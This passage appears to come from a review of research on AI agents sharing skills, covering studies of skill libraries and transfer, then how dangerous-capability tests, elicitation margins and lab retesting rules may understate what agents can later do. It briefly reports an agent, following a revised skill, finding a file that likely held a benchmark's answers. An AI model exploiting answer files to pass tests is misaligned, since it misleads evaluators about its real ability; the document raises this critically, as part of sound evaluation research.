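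On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, these functions raised GPT-4o's own success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. The researchers then gave them to an otherwise identical agent running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and its success rate rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. The weaker agent gained more in relative terms, which Zheng and colleagues emphasise, but less in percentage points (4.9, compared with 7.2 for GPT-4o). They didn't have GPT-4o-mini write its own functions, so the experiment can't show whether the borrowed ones helped it more than its own would have.

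The form of the skills may explain why this weak agent benefited when many of Lan and colleagues' weak agents didn't. A function that fills in a search form carries out every click, so the model has fewer steps to miss. The model still has to choose the right function and give it the right inputs, and this often went wrong. When a user wanted recipes for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, the agent picked a suitable search function but typed "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

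### Carrying a skill from one task to another

Even an agent's own skills can hurt its performance when it applies them to a different task. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, tested this with 11 models on office work, data science and tasks involving several apps. After each task, the agent turned what it had done into a skill it could retrieve later. No agent used another's skills, so differences between models can't explain the failures.

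One kind of agent wrote a single skill for each whole task, while another divided each task into parts and wrote a skill for each part. For example, an agent that has arranged coffee with Bob could store the whole procedure, or it could store a separate skill for finding a time when two people are free. That separate skill would also be useful for arranging a phone call.

Skills about whole tasks lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points when the agent wrote them as text and by 4.1 points when it wrote them as code. Skills about parts of tasks raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code. The effects varied widely between models. On the app tasks, with whole-task skills written as code, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.0%, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 7.4% to 14.4%.

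The agents that divided up their tasks differed from the others in how they worked as well as in their skills. To test the skills separately, Feng and colleagues gave them to the agents that didn't divide up their tasks. On all three tests, those agents did better with these skills, which were about parts of tasks, than with their own skills about whole tasks. This suggests that the skills themselves accounted for much of the difference between the two groups.

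Differences in how the functions were written and reused may explain why the results of *SkillWeaver* seem to conflict with the advantage of text over code. In *SkillWeaver*, GPT-4o tested and debugged its functions on the websites where it and GPT-4o-mini would later use them, while Feng and colleagues' agents wrote functions from single attempts and reused them on different tasks. Code can keep a weak model from forgetting steps, but an agent can adapt written advice more easily when the task changes.

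Feng and colleagues also propose a score for predicting which skills will be useful. Let c<sub>j</sub> be the similarity between a skill and the instructions for task j, out of N tasks. The score multiplies two quantities:

- **Specificity** is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. A skill that matches no task scores near 0.
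- **Abstractness** is exp(H(p)) / N, where p = softmax(c/0.1) converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and H is their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. A skill that is equally relevant to every task scores 1.

A skill scores low if it is relevant to few other tasks, such as one about a particular coffee with Bob, or if it is vague advice that resembles no task closely. The researchers ranked tasks by the average score of the skills the agents had retrieved. For agents that divided up their tasks, success rose from 22.8% in the lowest-scoring group of tasks to 31.0% in the highest. Agents also did better with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower-scoring half.

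An agent borrowing a skill could calculate this score before running the skill, since the calculation requires only the skill and descriptions of the tasks. But the score doesn't depend on the borrowing agent's model, and Feng and colleagues tested it only on skills that agents had written for themselves.

### Writing a skill with a teacher

A weak agent can also learn from a stronger agent's advice without copying its skill, as the student does from its Educator in *Socratic Skill Learning*. The main experiment used two Alibaba models, Qwen3.7 Plus as the student and Qwen3.7 Max as the Educator. The student practised on one task from each of 22 families of related tasks. Fresh agents with the same model as the student then used the student's skills on 155 other tasks from those families.

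The score is the average share of checks that an agent's work passed, with each family counting equally:

| Source of the skill | Score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.723 |
| The stronger model wrote it | 0.728 |
| The student wrote it and received advice afterwards | 0.748 |
| Software distilled it from trajectories | 0.761 |
| The student wrote it with advice during practice | 0.801 |

The stronger model's skills hardly helped, although it had practised on the same tasks and had the same three rounds to improve them. On finance tasks, they lowered the score by 5.5 points. This may be because strong models leave out steps that weaker ones need, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

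In one task, a student that received advice during practice had to find a wrong figure in a financial report. The Educator suggested recalculating the figures from other entries in the report. The student's first program flagged four figures, only one of which was wrong, so the student replaced the general arithmetic with specific accounting rules and found the error. The final skill included those rules, and a fresh agent used it successfully on a different report.

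The student needed less help from the Educator as it improved. The Educator offered a lesson in 73% of its regular reviews in the first round and 16% in the third. A second version, which used the Educator only when a question remained unresolved, cut the Educator's token use by 61.7% and scored 0.805.

Advice during practice also worked best for student and teacher models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, on a smaller set of 10 families. The gains over no skill were 3.1 and 8.2 points, compared with 1.2 and 5.8 for skills written by the stronger model, but these results come from single runs. The main comparison did not include a student that practised for three rounds without a teacher, so some of the gain in that comparison may have come from practice alone.

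## Whether sharing makes a group of agents more capable

A skill can help every agent that borrows it without letting the group do anything new. Suppose ten calendar assistants work for one company and only one of them has get_traffic. If the other nine copy it, the average assistant becomes more useful, but the company could already get traffic reports by sending every such request to the first assistant. There are three separate claims about what sharing does for a group:

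- A skill spreads, so that more agents can do what one of them could already do.
- A skill improves, because someone revises it using the experience of many agents.
- Agents combine skills that different agents developed, and can then do things that none of them could do before.

Spreading a skill raises average success (the share of tasks a typical member completes) but not coverage (the share at least one member can complete). Combining skills can raise coverage, and improving a skill can raise both.

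Researchers often make several of these claims together. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a common store of trajectories, which it expects to help agents learn from each other, save them from repeating work and support "cumulative capability growth at the population level". Each of these benefits needs separate evidence. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, also points out that the benefits of single skills don't add up to the effect of a whole library.

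### Giving weaker agents a stronger agent's skills

In *SkillX*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim. They had GLM-4.6, a strong open-weight model, attempt each training task four times and turn its successes into three kinds of written skill: plans for whole tasks, procedures for parts of tasks, and notes on using single tools. Their software merged near-duplicates and removed skills that named tools or inputs that don't exist. It also had the agent practise with tools it had rarely used or often misused. The researchers then gave the skill library to weaker models.

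| Model | Multi-step function calls, without → with library | Simulated everyday apps, without → with library |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.7% → 63.7% | 27.7% → 35.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% → 66.8% | 46.9% → 56.4% |
| GLM-4.6 (the provider) | 76.7% → 79.5% | 60.3% → 64.9% |

The skills spread, and average success rose. But on both tests, the two weaker models still did worse with the library than GLM-4.6 did without it, so a group that included GLM-4.6 could have completed more of these tasks by giving them all to that model. GLM-4.6's scores may also slightly overstate the library's benefit, because on each test they match the best of six versions that the researchers tried.

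Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 build their own skill libraries by the same method. In three of four comparisons, the model scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher with its own library than with GLM-4.6's. In the fourth, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% on function calls with GLM-4.6's library and 50.7% with its own. For models about as capable as the one that provides the skills, using a shared library seems mostly to save the work of building their own.

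### Why copying may not raise the average

Tagkopoulos and colleagues compare SkillFlow to lateral gene transfer, in which microbes pass genes to cells that aren't their offspring. Bacteria can spread resistance to an antibiotic this way much faster than if each species had to evolve it. Parts of the analogy fit well. In both cases, the provider keeps its copy, and the recipient gets a working part that it didn't have to develop. A cell also uses resources to maintain an extra gene, much as every declaration takes up space in an agent's context.

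The analogy fails for bad copies. A bacterium picks up DNA more or less at random, much of it useless or harmful, and cells with harmful genes tend to die out. A SkillFlow agent asks for a function by name, so it wastes far fewer transfers, but it installs the code without testing it, and no process removes functions that don't work. Gene transfer is a reason to expect skills to spread quickly among agents, but microbes benefit from it largely because of natural selection, and SkillFlow has no equivalent.

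Copying can spread through a population without making it better off. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of individuals who either learn for themselves or copy others. His argument also applies to traffic functions.

Suppose a working function is worth 10 units a month to an assistant, and writing one costs 4. Each month there is a 10% chance that the city changes its traffic service, which breaks every existing function. Some assistants write a new function every month, so theirs always works and they gain 6. Others pay nothing and copy last month's function from an assistant chosen at random. If p is the share of assistants that copy and u is the chance of a change, the share of copiers with a working function averages

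q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

When very few assistants copy, q is close to 90% and copiers gain about 9, so copying becomes more popular. As it spreads, copiers pick up more broken functions from each other. Once five in six assistants copy, q has fallen to 60% and copiers gain 6, the same as writers. The group's average gain is then the same as if none of them copied.

Whether this applies to agents depends on who decides which of them copy. In Rogers's model, evolution makes the more successful strategy more common until the two strategies do equally well. Owners who each chose what was best for their own assistant would reach the same balance. A single owner of the whole group could get a higher average, 7.1, by letting only half the assistants copy.

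Testing helps much more. Suppose every assistant tries its copied function and writes a new one only if the copy fails. They all end up with working functions, which others can copy the next month, and they write new ones in only one month out of ten. The average rises to 9.6, minus the effort of testing. In 1995, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, found more generally that copying can raise average success if it makes learning for oneself easier or more accurate.

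### How SkillClaw revises shared skills

Rogers's copiers never improve what they copy. In April 2026, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published a system that both tests shared skills and revises them. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, designed it for people who each run their own copy of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. It repeats the same cycle every day:

1. The software records users' sessions in full, including tool calls, error messages and the users' replies. Many failures come from a wrong input or a skipped check, which the agent's final answer wouldn't reveal.
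2. It groups the sessions by the skill they used, whoever the user was. Sessions that used no skill go into a group of their own.
3. An agent called the evolver reads each group together with the current version of the skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the group if the evidence is weak. In the group that used no skill, it looks for procedures worth saving.
4. At night, users' idle machines run the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the system accepts the new version only if it did better.
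5. The software copies the accepted skills to every user's agent for the next day.

The evolver reads successes and failures together so it can fix what went wrong without changing what worked. It is instructed to prefer small edits and to leave a skill unchanged if the skill was correct but the agent ignored it.

In one example, an agent had to search a user's Slack messages for everything the user needed to do. It retrieved every message in full and wasted attempts on the wrong network port. The revised skill included the correct port and instructions to scan previews first, then open only the messages that looked relevant.

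Ma and colleagues argue that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. They group sessions that use the same skill across different users and tasks, and call this a "natural ablation", although an ablation normally removes one component and keeps everything else the same. The groups can show where a skill tends to fail, but the cause may be the task or the user's machine instead of the skill.

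### The six-day trial

Ma and colleagues tried SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, ran the agents, the evolver and the nightly tests. The users' tasks came from WildClawBench, which has 60 tasks in six categories. The researchers report scores for four of the categories:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
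| Social Interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% |
| Search and Retrieval | 22.73% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% | 34.55% |
| Creative Synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% |
| Safety and Alignment | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 32.00% |

Three categories improved after the first night, when the system accepted one skill in each. The Search and Retrieval skill, for example, contained an instruction to check that a file exists before reading it.

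New skills can't explain the two later rises. Search and Retrieval rose from 30.00% to 34.55% after the third night, and Safety and Alignment rose from 24% to 32% after the fourth. On both nights, the system had no new skill to test in the category that rose. It reran the existing skills and got a higher score. Ma and colleagues attribute the Search and Retrieval gains to several improvements, ending with better search planning. But the system accepted only one new skill in that category, the file check, and rejected the search-planning skill on the fifth night.

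In Safety and Alignment, the system had accepted changes on each of the first three nights, but the score had not risen. Those changes may have helped without the benefit showing in the score because a measurement was low by chance, or the fourth night's measurement may have been high by chance.

The reported scores also couldn't fall, because the table apparently carries forward the best result so far. Social Interaction stays at exactly 60.34%, although the system retested the same skills on three nights and never beat that score. Scores recorded this way tend to rise even if nothing improves. If six measurements vary randomly around the same true score, the best will exceed the first by about 1.3 standard deviations on average.

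The reported gains average 9.1 points across the four categories. Without the two rises that followed retests, the average is 6.0. Chance may account for part of this smaller average too, since the score for one unchanged set of skills rose 8 points.

It is also unclear whether the new skills would help with other tasks. The users' tasks and the scores both came from WildClawBench, and the accepted Social Interaction skill had the name of a benchmark task, "03_task6". In another example, an agent followed a revised skill's instruction to look for useful files near its task and found one called gt_boxes.json. "GT" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file may have contained the correct answers.

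Most importantly, the trial didn't compare pooled experience with one user's experience. A fair test would also have run eight separate libraries, each revised every night from one user's sessions. The first-night gains suggest that revising skills can help, but they don't show that the gains depend on having many users. The same is true of a smaller test with three custom requests, in which one round of revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. Most of that gain came from a request to save a report, for which the agent had lacked details such as the required location or format.

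Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillSmith* that their system kept improving beyond SkillClaw's level on WildClawBench. The system saves space in the context window by moving reusable steps from written skills into tools, so this result isn't evidence for pooling either.

### Pooled experience compared with an agent's own

In *CONTRAMEM*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the SkillClaw trial lacked, but they pooled the experience of different models instead of different users. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted the same 200 practice tasks in simulated apps whose contents could change while the agent worked. A model then compared the three attempts at each task and wrote short skills about the differences that had affected the results. For example, if one agent guessed which item the user meant and changed the wrong one, while another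 asked first, the skill would tell agents to ask.

The researchers tested each model on 200 new tasks, using either the pooled skills or skills made in the same way from its own attempts:

| Model | No skills | Skills from its own attempts | Skills from all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.0% | 40.0% | 52.5% |

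On average, a model's own experience added 21.0 points, and pooling experience with two other models added another 8.2. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from pooling. Neither of the other models was clearly stronger, so it wasn't just copying a better agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 1.5 points from pooling and did worse on two of the five kinds of task.

The pooled skills drew on three times as many attempts as a single model's own skills, which might explain the gain by itself. Deng and colleagues checked this by letting GPT-5.5 attempt each practice task three times. On three kinds of task, it then completed 84 of 120 with skills from its own attempts and 93 with the pooled skills, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. In a second set of tests, weaker models did better with pooled skills than with their own in every case, but the researchers didn't match the number of attempts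 in those tests.

Carefully editing the shared skills helped about as much as pooling them. When the system added every proposed skill to the collection, GPT-5.5 completed 65.0% of the tasks in four categories. When the system instead merged or narrowed overlapping skills, the collection shrank by a quarter and the pass rate rose to 71.9%.

Yang and colleagues also compared sharing with learning alone when they tested FederatedSkill, in which agents send edits to a central server. Three agents worked through 20 families of related tasks, starting with no skills. When all three ran on GLM-5, they completed 45.8% of the tasks with sharing and 37.4% without. When they ran on three different models with the same software, sharing raised each agent's result by 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points, or 8 to 11 more tasks out of 166.

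However, the sharing agents also had help from an agent on the server, which tracked each one's weaknesses and rewrote skills to suit it. An isolated agent revised its skills with a single model call, so some of the benefit may have come from better editing rather than from sharing.

A further test on five of the families compared common skills with skills rewritten for each agent. Across all three models, the agents succeeded in 56 of 123 attempts when working alone, 61 with one common skill per family, and 74 with the rewritten skills. Qwen3.6-Plus did no better with the common skills than it had alone. Sharing seems to have helped mainly when the skills were adapted to the agents using them, which fits the evidence that a skill written for one model may not suit another.

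Sometimes sharing only divides the practice among several agents. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes ten agents that shared successful attempts and lessons while answering 50 questions each. Their success rate reached 62%, about what a single agent achieved after 500 questions, so the group took a tenth of the rounds but used the same total amount of experience. All ten agents also seem to have answered the same 50 questions in different orders, so an agent could probably look up how another had already answered its current question.

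### Combining what different agents discover

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) studies whether discoveries by different agents end up together in one agent. The agents do programming tasks and try to improve by rewriting their own software, including their tools. In each round, the system picks the two agents with the highest scores from an archive. An agent's score is its pass rate multiplied by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those that similar agents solve. Both agents see each other's past code changes and a record of a task that each had failed. Each then writes a new version of itself.

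The system without sharing was modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which one agent at a time rewrites itself and sees only its own history. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, the systems with and without sharing each produced 60 agents. The best agent scored 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

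The SWE-bench scores may not be comparable, because they may come from different numbers of tasks. The score of 71.0% is exactly 355 of the full test's 500 tasks, but 56.7% of 500 isn't a whole number. A score of 56.7% does match 34 out of 60, the number of tasks in the two smaller screening sets. The Polyglot comparison is probably sounder, because both scores fit 60 tasks, with 53 solved with sharing and 41 without. Even in that comparison, the two systems may have chosen which agents to develop in different ways, so sharing may not be the only cause of the difference.

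The history of the agents' tools is better evidence that they combined discoveries. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool improvements. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, five of which came from different parent agents. The best agent without sharing had only five. Other agents in that system had discovered the four missing improvements but had no way to pass them on.

Sharing also helped agents fix bugs in their own software. The researchers put bugs into one agent's software and paired that agent with a working one. Paired agents took 1.4 rounds on average to fix the bugs, compared with five for agents working alone.

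These results don't quite establish the third claim. An agent with eight useful tools may solve more tasks than any other agent, yet every task it solves might be one that another agent could already solve. Showing an increase in coverage would require finding tasks that the combined agent solved and that none of the agents it borrowed from could solve.

A simpler experiment shows this kind of combination in the game Little Alchemy 2, where players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Wool requires both scissors and a sheep, which come from separate lines of discovery. If one agent has worked towards scissors and another towards sheep, sharing lets them make wool, which neither could make alone.

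In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had groups of six GPT-3.5 agents play this game for 200 moves. In one kind of group, every agent could see which combinations each of the others had tried. In the other, the agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair.

The agents were poor at copying. They often took many moves to make an item that another agent had already shown them how to make, and the delay grew as the game went on. The two kinds of group did about equally well. The researchers then changed the rules so that each new item automatically appeared in the inventory of every agent in contact with its maker. Under these rules, groups did better than a single agent, and groups of pairs did better than groups in which everyone was connected. The researchers attribute the pairs' advantage to exploring different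 lines of discovery and combining them later, whereas fully connected agents all follow the first promising one.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, and on its own it explored no better than a player choosing items at random. Current agents would probably copy more reliably. If so, the version with automatic copying may better predict their behavior, and sharing everything with everyone could reduce useful variety within a group.

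*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) examines what to share and when. It uses the same game and treats the rules for sharing memories as programs that can respond to the state of the group. It measures coverage directly, by counting the items that at least one agent has discovered. However, its agents imitate how people make decisions, so language-model agents may need different rules.

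### Agents on Moltbook

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the sharing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of what agents do with less direction. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 28,683 non-spam posts from the network's first two weeks. Most of the agents acted on their own, though the researchers estimate that people partly steered 15% to 20% of active agents.

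Skills were a popular subject. Posts about how to build or do something received 181 comments on average, compared with 44 for posts about concepts. One post about a skill that turns emails into podcasts attracted more than 74,000 comments.

But agents rarely asked for anything. They made 11.4 statements for every question, whereas a transfer in SkillFlow always begins with a request. Comments were also spread very unevenly across posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, where 0 means that every post gets the same number and values near 1 mean that a few posts get almost all of them. The site's ranking may have caused some of this by promoting posts that were already popular.

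The researchers also read 138 comments closely. About 12% discussed applying what a post described, such as "Saving this to my local learnings". An agent can write that without saving a file, and a saved file may not help it do anything new. Chen and colleagues saw some agents refer back to earlier posts, but they do not claim that any agent understood what it read or acquired a skill. Finding out would require testing the agents before and after they read a post.

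In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, the same group (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) later studied 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments. They found that 93% of comments responded to the original post instead of joining a discussion with other commenters. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 in the third week, when more than half of posts received none.

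## What a test of an agent's abilities shows when its tools can change

An agent may pick up a skill from another agent, or from a post on Moltbook, months after its developer tested it. Developers run many of their tests before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. How accurate those results remain depends on which kind of ability the testers measured.

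### Three senses of ability

An agent's "ability" can mean three different things:

- **Unaided ability** is what the backbone model does with no tools.
- **Equipped ability** is what the agent does with the skills it has now.
- **Reachable ability** is what the agent could do with any skill it can find and use.

Suppose testers give a calendar assistant the same ten requests under three setups, without changing the model's weights. Three requests need only writing, such as a polite invitation to Bob; three need access to the calendar; and four need current traffic data. The model alone completes three. With its calendar functions, it completes six. If it can also search a library of functions, it finds get_traffic and completes nine, failing only on a request about a town that get_traffic doesn't cover.

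Unaided ability changes only when somebody retrains the model, and equipped ability changes only when somebody adds or removes a skill. Reachable ability can change without any action by the agent or its owner, because a stranger can publish a useful skill. A score for reachable ability therefore means little without the date of the test and the name of the library. Reachable ability is also hard to measure, since a trial run shows only what the agent found that day.

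Companies sometimes rate a model by what it can do with tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards, and one definition of the highest level for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model". On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

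### Why a test before release can understate an agent

The argument has four premises:

1. Useful skills will appear after the test.
2. The agent can find them.
3. The agent can use them.
4. The gain is large enough to matter.

If all four are true of the same task, a pre-release test of equipped ability underestimates what the agent will later do. The task must be the same because new spreadsheet skills, for example, don't make a chemistry test out of date.

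Public registries have grown so fast that useful skills for ordinary work will very likely keep appearing. That growth is weaker evidence about skills for dangerous tasks, which people may be less willing to publish openly. But this offers little reassurance to a tester worried about the worst case, because one good skill in a private collection would be enough to let an agent do a dangerous task.

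Whether an agent can find a new skill depends mostly on how its owner set it up. An agent with a fixed list of functions and no internet access will find none. Agents that can search often miss what they need, and newer models often open no skill when the list is long. These limits matter for predicting what an agent will do by itself, but much less for predicting misuse, because a person who wants the agent to have a skill can find and install it.

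The evidence on whether agents can use what they find is mixed, since skills from strong agents often made weak agents perform worse. However, companies worry most about their strongest models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve finished models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and noted that larger models often benefit more. Skills also helped every agent in SkillsBench, though the tasks were chosen to suit the skills. A strong model can probably use a good skill if it has the access the skill requires.

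### How large the gain can be

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. They include teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step and running it as an agent. Tests of different subjects use different units, so the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

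CEG = C′ / C

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as five times the training computation would.

Toolformer was a fairly small model that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so learning to use tools helped Toolformer on these tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The extra training took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training.

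Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the original computation, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model can afford to enhance one.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they relied on may have favoured tests on which their methods did well. A high figure can also mean that more training hardly helps on a particular test. Many gains were narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Developers have since built some of these techniques into ordinary training, so the 2023 figures don't show how much improvement is left in a 2026 model.

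Compute-equivalent gain is also not meaningful for many borrowed skills. For example, get_traffic provides live data, which training can't supply. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about agent software that lets a model run code or browse the web.

Pass rates are more informative for skills, but an average can hide the cases that matter most. In SkillsBench, for example, the gain on the flood-risk task was about four times the average gain. A gain like this could transform a longer project. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent has a 95% chance on four of them but only 2% on the other. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is

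0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.02 ≈ 1.6%.

A skill that raises the weak step to 70% raises the whole project to 57%. If two of the five steps had started at 2%, the same skill would have raised the project only from 0.03% to 1.2%. Before either agent had the skill, a test that scores only finished projects would give both a result close to zero, although one needs only that skill to succeed more often than not. Testers can tell the two agents apart by scoring each step separately.

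### Equipping the agent and leaving a margin

Testers can give an agent better tools than most users have, and then leave a margin for improvements the testers haven't thought of. Davidson and colleagues recommended both.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several methods, including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and agent software. The institute also varies the methods to match attackers with different levels of expertise and computing power.

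METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a more detailed procedure. Testers give the model the best available software and tools, try it on a set of practice tasks, and sort its failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works everywhere, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers fix them even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
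- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that works for one task but may cause trouble on others. Testers can fix them in the final test or, after working on them in practice, leave the rest as real failures.

At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to get better results.

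Skill libraries complicate this sorting. METR counts a lack of facts or advice about a particular task as a real failure, because no single piece of text added to every prompt would fix it. But an agent with a library can load a different text for each task, such as the flood-risk skill. If testers followed the procedure, the final score could therefore include a failure that one borrowed skill would remove. The procedure predates the SKILL.md format by 19 months, and METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

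Testers could have experts write skills for the kind of work in the test, to stand in for a future library. These skills might be better than the ones an agent will find in practice, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with expert-written skills than with the ones SkillFlow chose. The experts would need to work from separate practice tasks, since a skill written for the test itself might give away the answers.

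Testers also have some advantages over users, such as access to versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests. But a small team working for a few weeks can't try everything that many users try over several years. The margin has to cover the difference, and nobody knows how large it should be.

In March 2024, METR also reported preliminary experiments on this question, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR meant them to give only rough estimates of what modest extra effort could add. Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how much buffer a model needs. If the sixfold figure referred to training computation, a single enhancement with a gain above 20 would have used up the buffer on the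 tasks it helped with.

Testers can also build in a margin by making a test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. This rule would catch an agent that is already fairly close to succeeding, but it would miss the agent with a 1.6% chance of finishing the five-step project. A margin on the final score is therefore poor protection against one missing skill.

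### Which tools laboratories supply and when they retest

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests models at their highest settings, using versions that almost never refuse and "the best presently-available scaffolds" (the software around the model). It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, repeats this and adds safety margins. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

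The companies' rules on retesting would catch some changes in an agent's skills but not others:

| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | Would a newly published skill count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new leading model, a much more capable agent, a significant new feature or an unexpectedly large improvement | Not by itself, though OpenAI also watches for better elicitation techniques |
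| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced | Four times the effective training computation, or six months of improvements in elicitation | Yes, but possibly months later |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A risk report every three to six months on all publicly released models, with extra analyses for significantly more capable ones | Only if Anthropic chooses to consider it |

Under OpenAI's rules, a feature that lets an agent search a large skill library might be significant enough to require a new assessment. But when a calendar assistant copies a function from another agent, OpenAI hasn't changed anything it deploys. Anthropic's 2025 policy handled gradual change better because it could require a retest based on elapsed time alone. The company chose calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements' combined effect. The 2025 policy also told testers to consider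 the software, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, whereas the 2026 policy has no specific rule about which tools to supply.

Neither these companies' testing rules nor METR's procedure mentions skills that an agent takes from other agents. The AI Security Institute comes closest because its methods include groups of agents, but its example is several copies of one model that debate or criticise each other's answers, which doesn't involve borrowing skills.

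*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the highest level for cyberattacks.

European rules may push companies to test borrowing more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers must match their elicitation to the abilities of likely attackers and to how they expect people to use the model. They can do this partly by adjusting the model's tools. A company that expects its agents to load skills from a public library would therefore have good reason to let them do so in the test. The European Commission could begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according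 to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Davidson and colleagues argue that developers can use smaller margins if they monitor how people use their models after release and step in when an enhancement looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes monitoring and blocking among the company's safeguards. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computation. Monitoring works only while the model runs on servers that the developer controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take the model back or see which skills people add, so its margin has to last for as long as anyone uses the model.

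## What a borrowing agent depends on

An agent can lose an ability it gained from a borrowed skill. For example, if the city closes its traffic service, get_traffic stops working for every assistant that copied it. There are good arguments both that borrowing makes an agent less dependent on others and that it only makes the dependence harder to see.

| Kind of dependence | Why borrowing frees the agent | Why it may not |
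|---|---|---|
| Availability | The agent can run its copy when the provider is busy, unwilling or gone | The copy may call services or software that other people run |
| Maintenance | The agent can change its own copy | Nobody has to send it repairs |
| Judgement | The agent can keep or delete any skill | Somebody else, often a language model, decides what a library offers |
| Variety | No single provider can stop every agent | One flaw in a popular skill can stop every agent that uses it |

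The first argument is why Routier and colleagues let MAGIQUE agents learn skills. Part of the second argument is that an agent notices a refused request at once but may not notice that its copy of a skill is out of date.

The second argument needs correcting, because an assistant that delegates also depends on the traffic service. If the service closes, the provider can't answer either. Most of these dependencies exist either way, but borrowing makes the borrower responsible for dealing with them, and the borrower may know much less about the skill than the provider does.

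### If the provider disappears

If the agent that supplied get_traffic shuts down permanently, an assistant with a copy carries on as before, so the first argument is right at this point. But the copy may stop working later, when the provider is no longer there to repair it.

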